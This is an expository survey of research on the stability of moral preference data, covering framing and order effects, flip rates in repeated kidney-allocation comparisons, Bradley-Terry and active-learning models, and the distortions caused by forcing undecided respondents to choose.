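Most of the evidence on order effects comes from trolley problems. In the standard case, a runaway trolley is about to kill several workers, and someone can divert it onto a track where it will kill one person. In another version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a person off a bridge into its path.

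Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2011), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*, showed 50 people five versions of the trolley problem. Some people started with the standard case, diverting the trolley, and ended with pushing a person, while the others saw the versions in reverse. Participants rated from 1 to 6 whether the character should act. Diverting the trolley averaged 4.08 when it came first and 2.68 when it came last, and the share who disagreed with it rose from 32% to 68%. Pushing averaged 2.16 in both orders.

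Only three of the 20 people who began by rejecting the push had changed to approval by the time they reached the standard case, whereas 11 of the 17 who began by approving of diverting the trolley had switched to disapproval by the time they reached the push. Wiegmann and colleagues suggest that people feel a need to justify a prohibition, so someone who rejects the push may settle on a principle such as "you must not kill an innocent person" and apply it to everything that follows. Approving of an act would create less need for a principle. They did not test this explanation.

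Only 25 people saw each order, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but Schwitzgebel and Cushman found the same asymmetry in a much larger sample. On a seven-point scale of badness, diverting the trolley scored 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. The score for pushing changed much less, from 5.5 to 5.2. A kidney survey that opened with an outrageous allocation might therefore make respondents judge the ordinary ones that followed more harshly.

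Judging a specific case can also affect how people answer a general question afterwards. In one comparison, each participant judged either pushing a person into the trolley's path or dropping a person into it through a trapdoor. Participants then considered whether killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect. Both cases involve killing as a means, so which one participants saw should not have affected their answers. But 60% of the non-philosophers who had seen the push agreed that killing as a means is worse, compared with 50% of those who had seen the trapdoor.

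Showing two cases together can change which one seems worse. In six studies with 719 people, Landy and colleagues found in *Moral preference reversals* that people who judged acts separately rated directly killing one person to save many as worse than indirectly killing one person to save a few. The ranking reversed when the acts appeared side by side, so someone who saw only the separate ratings would predict the wrong choice between the two.

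### "Wrong", "forbidden" or "not permitted"

The wording of the answer scale can also affect responses. O’Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010), in *Wording effects in moral judgments*, had 740 people judge 15 acts on a nine-point scale, using one of four words. Average agreement was 5.81 for "wrong", 5.80 for "inappropriate", 5.59 for "forbidden" and 5.45 for "blameworthy". Where the word made a difference, it changed how strongly people judged the act but did not turn approval into disapproval. They concluded that studies using different words are still comparable.

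Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal (2017), in *It's not right but it's permitted*, objected that small differences can still matter. They gave 660 people dilemmas in which a smaller wrong would prevent a greater harm, and sometimes added that the act was legal or that it carried a four-year prison sentence. The act's legal status affected every kind of judgement, but the effect was almost twice as large for "impermissible" as for most other terms. People also judged the act more harshly when asked whether the character should do it than when asked whether it was wrong.

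A difference of a third of a point on a nine-point scale may not matter to a scientist comparing averages, but it matters more when a system treats the answer as an instruction. "Forbidden" sounds like a rule to enforce, while "wrong" may express disapproval that the person wouldn't want anyone to enforce. A person who calls an allocation "not permitted" may be reporting what they think the law is. If the system is meant to refuse certain allocations, the survey should ask people whether the system should refuse them.

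### How many judgements survive

In *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, Demaree-Cotton (2014) estimated that an average of 80% of answers would have stayed the same under a different framing, across the statistically significant effects she collected. Framing effects therefore do not show that most moral judgements depend on wording. In one experiment, people judged a man who lied about a defect in the car he was selling. When the buyer was a stranger in the first version and a friend in the last, 88% thought that lying to the friend was worse. In the opposite order, 66% did. From the difference, Demaree-Cotton concluded that 22% of answers depended on the order and 78% did not. She expected everyday convictions to be more stable, because the experiments mostly used strange and difficult dilemmas.

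McDonald and colleagues objected that a difference between two groups doesn't show how likely any individual is to change. Subtracting one group's percentage from the other's gives only the smallest share of people whose answers could have changed. In one experiment from Demaree-Cotton's own table, participants judged whether someone is morally obliged to shoot one captive to save the others. Among non-philosophers, 19% said yes when the person was "you" and 53% when he was "Jim". Among philosophers, the figures were 36% and 9%. In an equal mix of philosophers and non-philosophers, 27.5% would say yes for "you" and 31% for "Jim". Subtraction would suggest that the wording affected only 3.5% of answers, when at least 30% depended on it. Demaree-Cotton doubts that "you" and "Jim" are morally equivalent, but any wording that moves people in opposite directions causes the same problem.

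Researchers can count the changes directly only by giving both versions to the same people. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong did this for four kinds of framing effect in *Moral framing effects within subjects* (2021), and concluded that the results strengthened the case that some moral judgements are unreliable.

The dispute is partly about how much reliability is enough. If the corrected average of 0.22 is right, Demaree-Cotton's method implies that about 91% of answers would stay the same when opinion is evenly split. That could be enough for a philosopher who wants some initial reason to trust a judgement, but it is less reassuring for a system that makes thousands of allocations from one record. *Reliable but not home free?*, a 2016 reply to Demaree-Cotton, adds that wording can change the strength of a judgement even when the verdict stays the same. Storing only verdicts would miss that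 change, while storing ratings would preserve it and might lead the system to use it as a weight.

Coarser judgements may be less sensitive to framing. Dabbagh's *Intuitions about moral relevance* discusses a study in which framing did not affect people's views about which features of a case matter morally. If that holds more widely, we can be more confident in a survey's finding that people think children matter than in its estimate of how much.

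### When the frames are not equivalent

Some apparent framing effects may be reasonable responses to different information. The psychologist David Mandel argued that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". The sure option would then be better in the first description than in the second.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman replied that Mandel's reading should have the same influence whenever the words appear. In their study, people who had already answered a question about deaths gave answers about lives saved that were closer to their earlier ones, and vice versa. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also expected experts to know that the numbers were exact. Mandel's reading is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, though it could explain part of it.

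Either way, the answer is misleading in a record of moral preferences. If the respondent pictured at least 200 survivors and the system records the number as exactly 200, the respondent has sincerely answered a different question from the one on record. The wording "exactly 200 will live and 400 will die" removes that ambiguity and tells every respondent both outcomes.

### Language models as authors and respondents

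Language models can write hundreds of vignettes quickly. Sauter and Schirmer used GPT-4o to add context to existing dilemmas, instructing it to keep the possible actions, the number of people and the main outcomes the same. They then checked the results by hand, which matters because a model can easily change more than it was asked to.

Some researchers also use models in place of respondents. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) had 374 Americans and four models rate 30 acts, or versions with a few words changed, on a scale from −4 to 4. On the original wording, the models' ratings matched people's almost perfectly. But in an item about a man who cut off an elder's beard, changing "to shame him" to "to shave him" raised the average human rating from −2.94 to 0.48 and GPT-4o-mini's only from −3.90 to −3.82. Across all the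 acts, rewording moved human ratings by 2.20 points on average and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42. A survey tested only on that model would have missed changes in meaning that people noticed.

Those models are now old, and newer ones may handle such changes better. But studies from 2026 still find that models and people respond to different things. In Sauter and Schirmer's comparison, most of the 22 models reacted most to explicit benefits, while people reacted most to personal relationships. In one of the surveys by Weeber and colleagues, people playing a landlord were less willing to invite transgender applicants to a viewing, while most of the models trained to follow instructions were slightly more willing. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) found that five models ranked a doctor's moral character much as people did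 but rated whistleblowers as more helpful and less self-interested than people did.

Models can still help find ambiguous wording before a survey begins. But even a model that perfectly imitated the average respondent would not reveal what a particular person thinks about parents and kidneys.

### Measuring the effect of wording

Researchers can measure framing effects by counterbalancing, or using each wording and each order equally often. In the kidney survey, half the vignettes might state the years a patient would gain with the transplant, and half the years they would lose without it. Researchers then add a term for the wording to the regression. If the "lose" wording moves the rating by 0.5 points and having children moves it by 0.8, the effect of the wording is more than half as large as the effect of having children.

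The two versions of a vignette have to differ in only one respect. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, a 2026 audit of negated wording, points out that different answers to two paraphrases are not evidence of failure if the paraphrases could reasonably mean different things. Replacing "gain" with "lose" is a fair test only if the rest of the sentence makes the outcomes identical.

Counterbalancing across people protects a group's average from order effects, but not an individual's answers. If half the respondents see the harshest case first and half see it last, the average falls somewhere in between, but each person has still answered in only one order. To measure the effect on one person, the survey must give that person both versions, preferably far enough apart that the earlier answer doesn't influence the later one.

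Testing alternative wordings requires more answers as the survey gains detail. If each of the four details in the kidney vignette has two possible wordings, the 24 cases become 24 × 16 = 384 versions. No respondent has to answer them all, but even a simple regression has eight effects to estimate instead of four, so 40 answers provide five per effect instead of ten. A vignette that mentions only children and years of life has six cases and 24 versions, few enough for one person to answer every one.

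## Pairwise comparisons and the stability of moral choices

Researchers like pairwise comparisons because people can usually say which of two options they prefer even when they can't put a number on either. A preference model then estimates the numbers from these choices, so the estimates are only as reliable as the choices. People often change their answer when researchers show them the same pair again.

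### How choices become weights

The usual model for these answers is named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. It gives each option a score and treats the higher-scoring option as the more likely choice, but not a certain one. In the version common in kidney research, a patient's score is a weighted sum of their features, so only the differences between the two patients matter:

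ln [P(A) / P(B)] = *w*₁ × (difference in feature 1) + *w*₂ × (difference in feature 2) + …

The left side is the log-odds of choosing A, the natural logarithm of the chance of choosing A divided by the chance of choosing B. It is zero when the two choices are equally likely.

Suppose a person's weights are 0.5 per dependent child and 0.1 per year of life gained. Patient A, with two children and 10 years to gain, scores 1.0 + 1.0 = 2.0. Patient B, with no children and 15 years to gain, scores 1.5. The difference of 0.5 makes the odds of choosing A about 1.65 to 1, or a 62% chance. If the person answered this question twice without remembering the first answer, they would choose A both times 39% of the time and B both times 14% of the time. The two answers would therefore agree about 53% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected from two coin tosses.

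| Difference in score | Chance of choosing A | Chance that two answers agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 53% |
| 1 | 73% | 61% |
| 2 | 88% | 79% |
| 3 | 95% | 91% |

Software starts with a guess at the weights, calculates how probable the person's actual answers would be if the guess were right, and adjusts the weights until those answers are as probable as possible. With only one feature, a single formula gives the weight. If 100 pairs differ only in that one patient has an extra child, and the person picks that patient 62 times, the weight on a child is ln(62/38), or about 0.5.

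The ratio between the weights gives the person's trade-off, so here one child counts as much as five years of life. The size of the weights reflects how consistently the person chooses. Doubling them to 1.0 and 0.2 keeps the same trade-off but raises the chance of choosing A from 62% to 73%. A system that always gives the kidney to the higher scorer uses only the ratio.

If the person instead picks the patient with the extra child all 100 times, no weight fits best, because a larger one always fits slightly better. Software usually deals with this by penalising large weights, so the strength of the penalty determines how sure the person appears to be.

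### Asking the same question again

The flip rate is the share of a person's answers to a repeated question that differ from their most frequent answer. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, measured it by asking people to compare kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, including six pairs of patients that appeared in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and swapped the patients between left and right to make the repeats harder to recognise. They ran the study twice, analysing 19 people who saw four features per patient and then 52 who saw five.

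When almost everyone agreed on who should get the kidney, people flipped 1% of the time or less. On the four pairs that divided participants, average flip rates ran from 10% to 14%. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10% to 18%, but its results for individual pairs support the lower figures. One of the four pairs came from the kidney interviews, where a patient with a dependent would gain 10 years and a patient without one would gain 20. Answers to it split almost evenly, 53% to 47%, yet participants gave their own usual answer 86% of the time on average.

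People varied widely in how consistently they answered. Only five of the 52 gave the same answer every time to every repeated pair, while some split their answers to a controversial pair evenly. Misclicks probably explain little of this. In the larger study, people saw a confirmation window after every choice and went back to change their answer less than 2% of the time.

*Moral Change or Noise?* reports a similar study with more people and eight features. Keswani and colleagues analysed the 404 of 1,410 participants who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. Each session again had 60 comparisons, and six pairs appeared twice per session. Average flip rates ranged from 6% to 20%, depending on the pair. People who drop out or fail attention checks are probably less careful than those who stay, so flip rates in the general public may be higher.

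Both papers calculate flips the same way, although one sentence in *Moral Change or Noise?* describes the measure backwards. Someone who chooses A 86% of the time has a flip rate of 14%, but two of their answers will match only about 76% of the time, not 86%, because either answer could be the unusual one.

The measure also makes people look steadier when they have answered only a few times. Someone who chose by coin toss six times would have an average flip rate of about 34%, not 50%, because whichever patient they picked more often counts as their usual choice. Small differences between the two papers' figures mean little, because a person with three sessions in *Moral Change or Noise?* gave six answers per pair, while a person with a complete record in the larger of Boerstler's studies gave 20.

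Moral choices do not seem unusually unstable. In *Experience and rationality under risk*, an experiment on lotteries, people who repeated a choice between two options they valued almost equally gave the same answer 71% of the time. Because that study compared two answers directly, its 29% reversal rate is comparable to the 24% implied by a flip rate of 14%. But inconsistency has more serious consequences when the choice is which patient receives a kidney, since people choosing between lotteries risk only their own winnings.

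### Close calls and conflicting features

Keswani and colleagues designed their repeated pairs to vary in how much the features conflicted. In the easiest pairs, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In the harder pairs, the features split two against two or four against four. People changed their choices less often on the easiest pairs than on the rest.

Boerstler and colleagues found no clear link between flips and the number of features on which two patients differed. Two of their pairs differed on all five features, but one had a flip rate of 1% and the other 14%. The two papers are compatible because features can differ without conflicting. If one patient is better off on every feature, the choice is easy regardless of how many features there are.

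How close the choice was mattered more. Boerstler and colleagues fitted weights to each person's answers and used them to calculate the gap between the two patients' scores for that person. On controversial pairs, people were more stable when the gap was wider, with a correlation of 0.43, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. The researchers first rescaled everyone's weights to the same overall size. Without this step, people who answered erratically would have small weights, which would make every pair look close. *Moral Change or Noise?* found the same link but does not describe rescaling, so part of its result may come from the method.

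Haste does not seem to be the main reason people departed from their usual answers. On the pair that split participants almost evenly, they took an average of 13.7 seconds to give an unusual answer and 9.1 seconds to give their usual one. They seem to have hesitated, although someone who is indifferent between the options could also choose differently each time while following a steady rule.

### Drift in the fitted models

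Six repeated pairs can't show whether someone's whole way of deciding has changed. Both teams therefore fitted a separate model to each session's answers and checked how often models from different sessions predicted the same choice of patient in new pairs. In Boerstler's studies, two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of pairs, and models of two different people agreed on about 74%.

These figures understate how consistent people are. The models used to compare different people drew on all of each person's sessions, which made them more reliable than models built from one session. Boerstler and colleagues also simulated participants who followed a fixed list of priorities without mistakes. Models of the same simulated participant's different sessions still agreed only 88% of the time, because 60 answers are too few to determine a model exactly. Boerstler and colleagues took the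 gap between this 88% and the 80% for real participants as evidence that real participants changed how they decided. But a person with fixed priorities who sometimes made mistakes would also score below 88%.

Timing gives better evidence of drift. If people only made random slips, their models from two sessions should agree equally well whether the sessions were two days apart or eight. *Moral Change or Noise?* found that agreement fell as the gap grew, but the correlation was only −0.12, so most people's priorities probably drifted little over a week or so.

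Participants with less stable preferences were harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues divided participants at the median on two measures: how often they flipped, and how well their session models agreed. Of the 404 participants, 147 were in the more stable half on both measures and 153 were in the less stable half on both. The researchers then trained a neural-network version of the Bradley-Terry model on 80% of each person's answers and tested it on the rest. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the less stable group than for the more stable group. When they instead trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on everyone's answers together, the gap was 5 points, but the model made more errors for every group.

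Some of that extra error is unavoidable, since no model can reliably predict a random flip. But for the 153 least stable people, predictions also tended to get worse the further a question was in time from the training session, so a record of their preferences can go out of date within days. The trend was clear for models trained on three of the four sessions tested.

### Moral learning or fatigue

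Keswani and colleagues also used entropy to track how many features each person's choices drew on. Entropy is zero when one feature decides everything and highest when all eight count equally. Among the 196 people who flipped least, it tended to fall from session to session as they simplified their rule, giving more weight to their most important feature.

The 208 people who flipped more kept using many features. For 55 of them, the fitted models stayed fairly steady, which suggests a complicated but stable view that is hard to apply to difficult cases. For the other 153, who answered faster than the 55, the fitted weights on each feature kept changing. Some may have been rethinking their priorities each time. Others may have been answering almost at random, which would also make the weights change.

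Simplifying is just as ambiguous. Suppose a participant weighs children, years gained, waiting time and drinking in her first session, but by her fourth she considers only years gained. Her choices would be the same whether she had concluded that nothing else should determine who gets a kidney or had grown tired after 180 comparisons and fallen back on the number that was quickest to compare.

After the fifth session, participants rated how much each feature had influenced them. The people who flipped least tended to name more features as influential than their choices reflected. Someone who had decided that a feature was irrelevant would have little reason to call it influential, so some of them may have been taking a shortcut. But the difference between the groups was borderline, and it disappeared when people ranked the features instead of rating them.

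Asking people for their reasons can reveal information that their choices don't show. One participant in the kidney interviews had said that the hours a patient could work after a transplant should not matter, but realised while comparing two patients that being able to work might indicate a better quality of life. If only the choices were recorded, this change of mind would look like a weight that rose from zero for no apparent reason. Keswani and colleagues call this lack of information about people's reasons a fundamental limitation of learning from choices.

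### Which session should the system follow?

Suppose the woman who simplified her rule valued a child at five years of life in her first session and at one year in her last. Patient A has two children and would gain 10 years, while patient B has no children and would gain 15. With her first weights, the system gives the kidney to patient A, because 10 + 10 is more than 15. With her last weights, it gives the kidney to patient B, because 10 + 2 is less than 15.

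Relying on her latest session makes sense if she learned what she thinks by making the choices. Few people have considered who should get a kidney, and research on unfamiliar decisions suggests that early choices are often unstable and settle with practice. Her latest answers are also the closest to what she believes now. Some training methods already give recent choices more weight.

If she became tired later, her first session may be a better guide, because she seems to have considered everything on the page then. People who ask a system to make life-and-death decisions for them presumably want it to use the judgement they show when they are paying attention, not the shortcuts they take at the end of a long survey.

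Combining all the sessions works best if her view never changed and she only made random errors. Five sessions would then cut the margin of error on each weight by more than half compared with one. But if her view changed, the combined weight for a child might be about three years, and Patient A would win by 16 to 15 because of a trade-off she never held.

The remaining option is to follow none of the sessions until she has explained why they differ. Keswani and colleagues suggest showing inconsistent answers to people who seem to have complex views, and asking further questions of those whose views are still forming. This takes more of her time, and the conversation may change her mind. But if the system should act on what she would endorse on reflection, the dates of the sessions aren't enough to decide which one to follow. Combining sessions is a reasonable default when a person's models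 agree as well over long gaps as over short ones. When agreement falls as the gap grows, the designer should show her a pair for which the early and late models predict different choices, and ask which choice she stands by.

### Rules that a weighted sum misses

A person can also look unstable because the model of their preferences is wrong. Three of the kidney interviewees cared only whether a patient had children, not how many. A model that uses the number of children will keep mispredicting someone with that view, even if the person always answers the same comparison the same way.

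In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) built a model that can learn such rules. It transforms each feature to best fit the person's choices, for example by treating any number of children as the same, and then adds up the results. One feature can also change how the others count. The researchers tested the model on data from Boerstler's two studies by measuring held-out agreement, which is how often a preference model matches answers not used to build it.

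The new model matched 90% of held-out answers in both studies. Logistic regression, which fits a weighted sum, matched 90% and 89%, so the new model's extra complexity barely improved accuracy on average. A separate Bradley-Terry model matched 90% in one study but only 78% in the other. Since logistic regression uses nearly the same formula, the lower figure probably reflects how the researchers fitted the model more than how people think.

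Models with similar average accuracy can still differ in ways that matter to an individual. In the new model of one participant's choices, years of life counted only when a patient had no dependents, and the first dependent mattered far more than the second. This model matched 78% of the person's held-out answers. Logistic regression missed both rules and matched 76%, a difference well within the margin of error. But if two patients both have dependents and differ only in years gained, any weighted sum that gives some weight to years will favour the one who would gain more, although this participant apparently did not care about years in such cases.

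### Choosing the next question

Choosing comparisons at random wastes many questions. If someone has already chosen a parent who would gain 10 years over a childless patient who would gain 15, there is little point in asking whether they would choose a parent who would gain 20 over the same patient. Active learning avoids this by using earlier answers to make each new question as informative as possible.

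Suppose a designer knows only that a person counts a patient's having a child as worth between 0 and 10 extra years of life. The most useful question compares a parent of one child with a childless patient who would gain five more years of life than the parent. If the person chooses the parent, they value a child at more than five years, and the next question uses a gap of 7.5 years. Five questions like this narrow the range from 10 years to about four months.

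Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023), in *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, tested active learning on 193 people recruited through Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Each person compared policies for allocating intensive-care beds during the Covid-19 pandemic, answering ten questions chosen by an algorithm and ten chosen at random. Software then recommended one policy based on each set of answers, and participants chose between the two. Of the 155 people who had a preference, 94 chose the policy based on the algorithm's questions and 61 chose the other.

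This is an advantage for the same number of questions. But participants took an average of 6.5 minutes in a single sitting, so the study could not detect drift in their answers. The final verdict also depended on one answer per person, which some people might have reversed the next day.

Active learning has a weakness in moral surveys because the most informative questions are close calls, on which people change their answers most often. Someone with weights of 0.7 per child and 0.1 per year values a child at seven years. On the opening question above, they would choose the parent only 55% of the time. The other 45% of the time, a method that strictly halved the range would rule out seven years and never return to it.

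Practical methods are more forgiving. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, tested two of them on simulated people. One asks about the pair closest to the current dividing line between choosing A and choosing B. The other, a Bayesian method, keeps a probability for each possible set of preferences instead of ruling any out, and asks the question that should reduce its uncertainty most. Both learned faster than random questioning when preferences stayed the same and fitted the model.

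The researchers then changed the simulated people's preferences partway through, for example by dropping every feature but one. With five features, the Bayesian method often overtook random questioning again. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both methods often did no better than random questioning, and sometimes did worse, because their questions were based on answers that no longer applied. These changes were more abrupt than the slight drift that most people showed in *Moral Change or Noise?*, so the danger is probably greatest for people whose priorities shift a lot.

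Active learning also lost its advantage when the assumed model was wrong. Some simulated people followed if-then rules, some let one feature change the importance of another, and some used information that the survey left out. The further their reasoning was from the assumed weighted sum, the less the actively chosen questions helped, until random questions worked about as well.

The effect of noise depended on its source. If people had fixed weights and made errors mostly on close calls, the Bayesian method still beat random questioning. If the weights varied between questions, active learning gave almost no benefit. Boerstler's results on close calls resemble the first kind of noise, while the 153 least stable people in *Moral Change or Noise?* may show the second.

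Designers can adapt the method by giving old answers less weight or by allowing features to interact, but as Keswani and colleagues point out, most such fixes require knowing in advance which problem to expect. An algorithm that assumes a weighted sum gathers most of its answers near that model's dividing line. If the designer later switches to a model with thresholds, the designer may learn little from those answers about where the thresholds are. Including some random pairs is an easy precaution against this.

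## What forced comparisons leave out

Random pairs give some protection against choosing the wrong formula, but some of what people care about never shows in their answers to single cases, whichever pairs they see. To study this, Flanigan and Si model a person as having several priorities, such as saving the most people, protecting family and sharing harm fairly. Each priority has a weight and ranks whole rules, or complete plans for every case that might come up. They prove that the Bradley-Terry model is a special case of theirs, which holds when how a priority ranks the options in one case never depends on what happens in the others, and when people can always settle a conflict between their priorities. They drop these two assumptions one at a time.

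### Priorities about the whole rule

Suppose a hospital will have two kidneys this year and, for each one, must choose between two patients who differ only in whether they live in the north or the south of the city. Clara mainly wants the two districts to get equal shares (weight 0.9), but she lives in the north and slightly favours her neighbours (weight 0.1). A plan scores 1 for equal shares if each district gets one kidney and 0 if not. Its score for favouring neighbours is the fraction of kidneys that go north.

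| First kidney | Second kidney | Equal shares (× 0.9) | Neighbours (× 0.1) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | North | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| North | South | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| South | North | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| South | South | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Now a survey asks Clara who should get the first kidney, without mentioning the second. If the second will go south, choosing the northern patient raises the total from 0 to 0.95. If the second will go north, the same choice lowers the total from 0.95 to 0.10. If she gives both possibilities equal weight, the gain of 0.95 and the loss of 0.85 leave the northern patient ahead by an average of 0.05. That small lead comes entirely from her fondness for her neighbours, because her wish for equal shares counts equally for both patients.

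Clara leans north again when the survey asks about the second kidney, so a system that always picks the higher-scoring patient sends both kidneys north. That plan scores 0.10, when another plan would have scored 0.95. Asking her a thousand more times wouldn't help, because her answers would look like those of someone who cares only about neighbours and often makes careless mistakes.

Flanigan and Si prove that this holds whenever a priority gives equally strong reasons for both options in every comparison. Single-case answers then contain no information about the priority's weight, even if the system's designer already suspects that the person holds it. The proof assumes that people give equal weight to every way the other cases might go. A real respondent might instead assume that the south already gets most of the kidneys, and choose the northern patient to even things up. Her answer would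 then reflect her main priority, but also an assumption that nobody recorded.

Reasons balance exactly only in neat cases like this one. More often, a priority about the whole rule will slightly affect the answers, and the preference model will misrepresent that effect. Suppose 55% of the patients live in the north, and Clara wants only for each district's share of kidneys to match its share of patients. With two kidneys, the best plan is still one each. But sending both south would miss her target by 55 percentage points, while sending both north would miss it by 45, so she leans north on each question if she doesn't know where the other kidney will go. A Bradley-Terry model can fit these answers perfectly by giving northern patients a higher score, as if she preferred them, and the system again sends both kidneys north instead of one to each district.

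Equal treatment is also hard to record case by case. Someone who thinks race should make no difference wants the rule to give the same result in two cases that differ only in a patient's race. Either result may be acceptable as long as the two match, so an answer to one case doesn't show that they must match. A person who wants to help whoever has received least so far has a similar problem, because a description of two patients rarely includes what the rule has done for everyone else.

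Flanigan and Si suggest that priorities like these may explain some of the inconsistency in moral surveys. A respondent who imagines a different background each time could answer the same pair differently without changing her mind. They prove that this can happen, but they did not survey anyone about such priorities, so their work does not show how often it does. A designer who suspects such a priority can ask about the rule directly, for example, "Out of 100 kidneys, how many should go to the north?" A single answer would reveal the rule, which cannot be inferred from Clara's choices between patients.

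### Torn or indifferent

The other assumption is that people can always settle on an answer. A Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two patients' scores, which leaves out how much the person thought was at stake. Flanigan and Si add up the reasons for each patient separately. Suppose someone gives children and years of life a weight of 0.5 each, with both features measured from 0 to 1. In one pair, patient A is ahead by 0.8 on children and patient B by 0.7 on years, so the reasons come to 0.40 for A and 0.35 for B. In another pair, the leads are only 0.16 and 0.06, so the reasons come to 0.08 and 0.03. A Bradley-Terry model treats the two pairs identically because the difference is 0.05 in both.

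In the fuller model, a person is indifferent when the reasons on both sides add up to less than some threshold. They are torn when the total is above that threshold but the difference between the sides, as a fraction of the total, is below a second threshold. If both thresholds are 0.25, this person is torn over the first pair, because the difference of 0.05 is 7% of the total of 0.75. They are indifferent about the second pair, because the total is 0.11.

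People do seem to feel undecided about some comparisons. Flanigan and Si reanalyzed the transcripts of the kidney interviews for signs of indecision, such as hedging, going back and forth, or discomfort at having to choose. They found at least one sign in 18 of the 20 interviews, and in eight interviews the signs appeared in two or more of the three comparisons. These counts probably overstate how often people are undecided, because the list of signs included phrases as common as "I guess" and the interviewers had picked difficult pairs on purpose. Keswani and colleagues counted only six participants who expressed uncertainty or a lack of confidence.

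In an experiment reported in *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked 122 people 15 questions each about which of two patients should get a kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking and number of young dependants. Sixty participants had to choose a patient, while the other 62 could also say that the hospital should flip a coin. The second group chose the coin flip in 275 of their 930 answers, or about 30%.

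Undecided people do not seem to choose at random when forced to pick between two patients. The more popular patient in each pair got 83% of the answers when people had to choose. In the group that could also answer with a coin flip, that patient got 77% if the coin flips are split evenly between the two patients and 89% if they are ignored. If the two groups were otherwise alike, roughly 70% of the answers that would have been coin flips went to the more popular patient when people had to choose.

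A forced answer from an undecided person is usually more than a random guess, but the person may not want anyone to act on the preference behind it. McElfresh and colleagues describe two kidney patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. Participants overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the lighter drinker when forced to choose, but most preferred to flip a coin when they had that option. A system built on the forced answers would turn down the heavier drinker every time. The "treat equally" option in the driverless-car surveys revealed a similar gap between leaning towards a group and wanting a rule that favours it.

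### How forced answers distort the weights

Flanigan and Si used a simulation to estimate how much damage forced answers do. They created 40 simulated people, each with different weights on five features. An active-learning algorithm had each person choose between patients until its estimates stabilized, and it treated every answer as following a Bradley-Terry model. The simulated people did follow that model when they had a clear preference. When they were torn or indifferent, they followed one of three habits: flipping a coin, going by their most important feature on which the patients differed, or picking the patient most like themselves.

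All three habits distorted the weights. The researchers added up the differences between the true and estimated weights, and the total reached 14% to 24% of its maximum possible value of 2. When respondents went by the most important feature, that feature's estimated weight was inflated in 38 of the 40 runs. When they picked patients similar to themselves, the weights shifted towards the features on which they scored highly in 35 of the 40. Coin flips caused errors in no particular direction.

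The researchers then had a system use the estimated weights to choose among five patients at a time. Its loss is how far the chosen patient's true score falls below the best available patient's. They report the average loss as a share of the typical gap between the best and worst patients, and the worst-case loss as a share of the largest gap possible.

| What undecided people did | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
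|---|---|---|
| Flipped a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Went by their most important feature | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picked the patient most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

A smaller example shows why the two columns differ so much. Suppose a person's true weights are 0.6 for children and 0.4 for years of life, but the system has estimated 0.5 for each. If both features take random values between 0 and 1, the estimated weights rank the two patients wrongly in only about 6.5% of pairs. In most of those pairs the patients have similar true scores, so choosing the wrong one lowers the true score only slightly. Averaged over all pairs, the loss is about 1% of the typical gap between two patients' true scores.

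The worst case is a pair in which patient A scores 1 on children and 0 on years, and patient B scores the reverse. A's true score is 0.6 and B's is 0.4, but the estimated weights make them equal. If the system breaks the tie in favour of B, it chooses the patient whose true score is 0.2 lower, which is 20% of the largest possible gap. Moderate errors in the weights rarely matter for ordinary patients, but matter a great deal when each patient is far ahead on a different feature.

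The reassuring average loss depends on who is on the waiting list. The simulation drew every feature independently, so extreme trade-offs were rare. If a real list consisted mostly of young people without children and older parents, such trade-offs would be common and the average loss would be higher.

The size of the loss also affects how bad the mistake is. With the thresholds in this simulation, a person comparing two patients who are as different as possible on every feature is torn if the true scores differ by less than 0.25. The worst-case losses of 17% and 21% therefore probably occur when the person would have been torn anyway, and Flanigan and Si don't claim that the weighted total settles what a torn person prefers. A loss of 39% is more serious, because the person would have clearly preferred the other patient. The experiment by McElfresh and colleagues suggests that most people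 don't choose purely at random when forced to decide, but nobody has measured how many favour patients like themselves.

### Letting people answer "undecided"

An obvious remedy is to let people say they are undecided, which avoids the distortions and, in a second simulation, also made learning much faster. Flanigan and Si compared three approaches over 100 questions, with both thresholds at a moderate 0.4. When the algorithm used the undecided answers, the total error in the weights fell to 0.014. With forced answers it was 0.16, even though these simulated people resolved every close call exactly as a Bradley-Terry model assumes. Collecting undecided answers but discarding them was worst, with an error of 0.34, because this removes close calls and low-stakes pairs and so biases the remaining data.

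How quickly the error falls may matter more than the final figure. When respondents could answer "undecided", the error fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions, a realistic number to ask a volunteer. By then the average loss was 0.03%, compared with 1.2% for forced answers.

An "undecided" answer is informative because it puts both an upper and a lower bound on the weights. Suppose patient A is as far ahead as possible on children and patient B on years, and these are the only two features. With a threshold of 0.4, a person is torn if the two weights differ by less than 0.4, so "undecided" means the weight on children is between 0.3 and 0.7. A forced choice of patient A suggests only that this weight is above 0.5, and not very reliably if the weight is close to 0.5.

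In simulations, the algorithm learned about as quickly when people could only say they were undecided as when they could say whether they were "torn" or "indifferent." It also learned about as quickly when it had to estimate the thresholds along with the weights. Forced answers worked better only when people were undecided about nearly everything.

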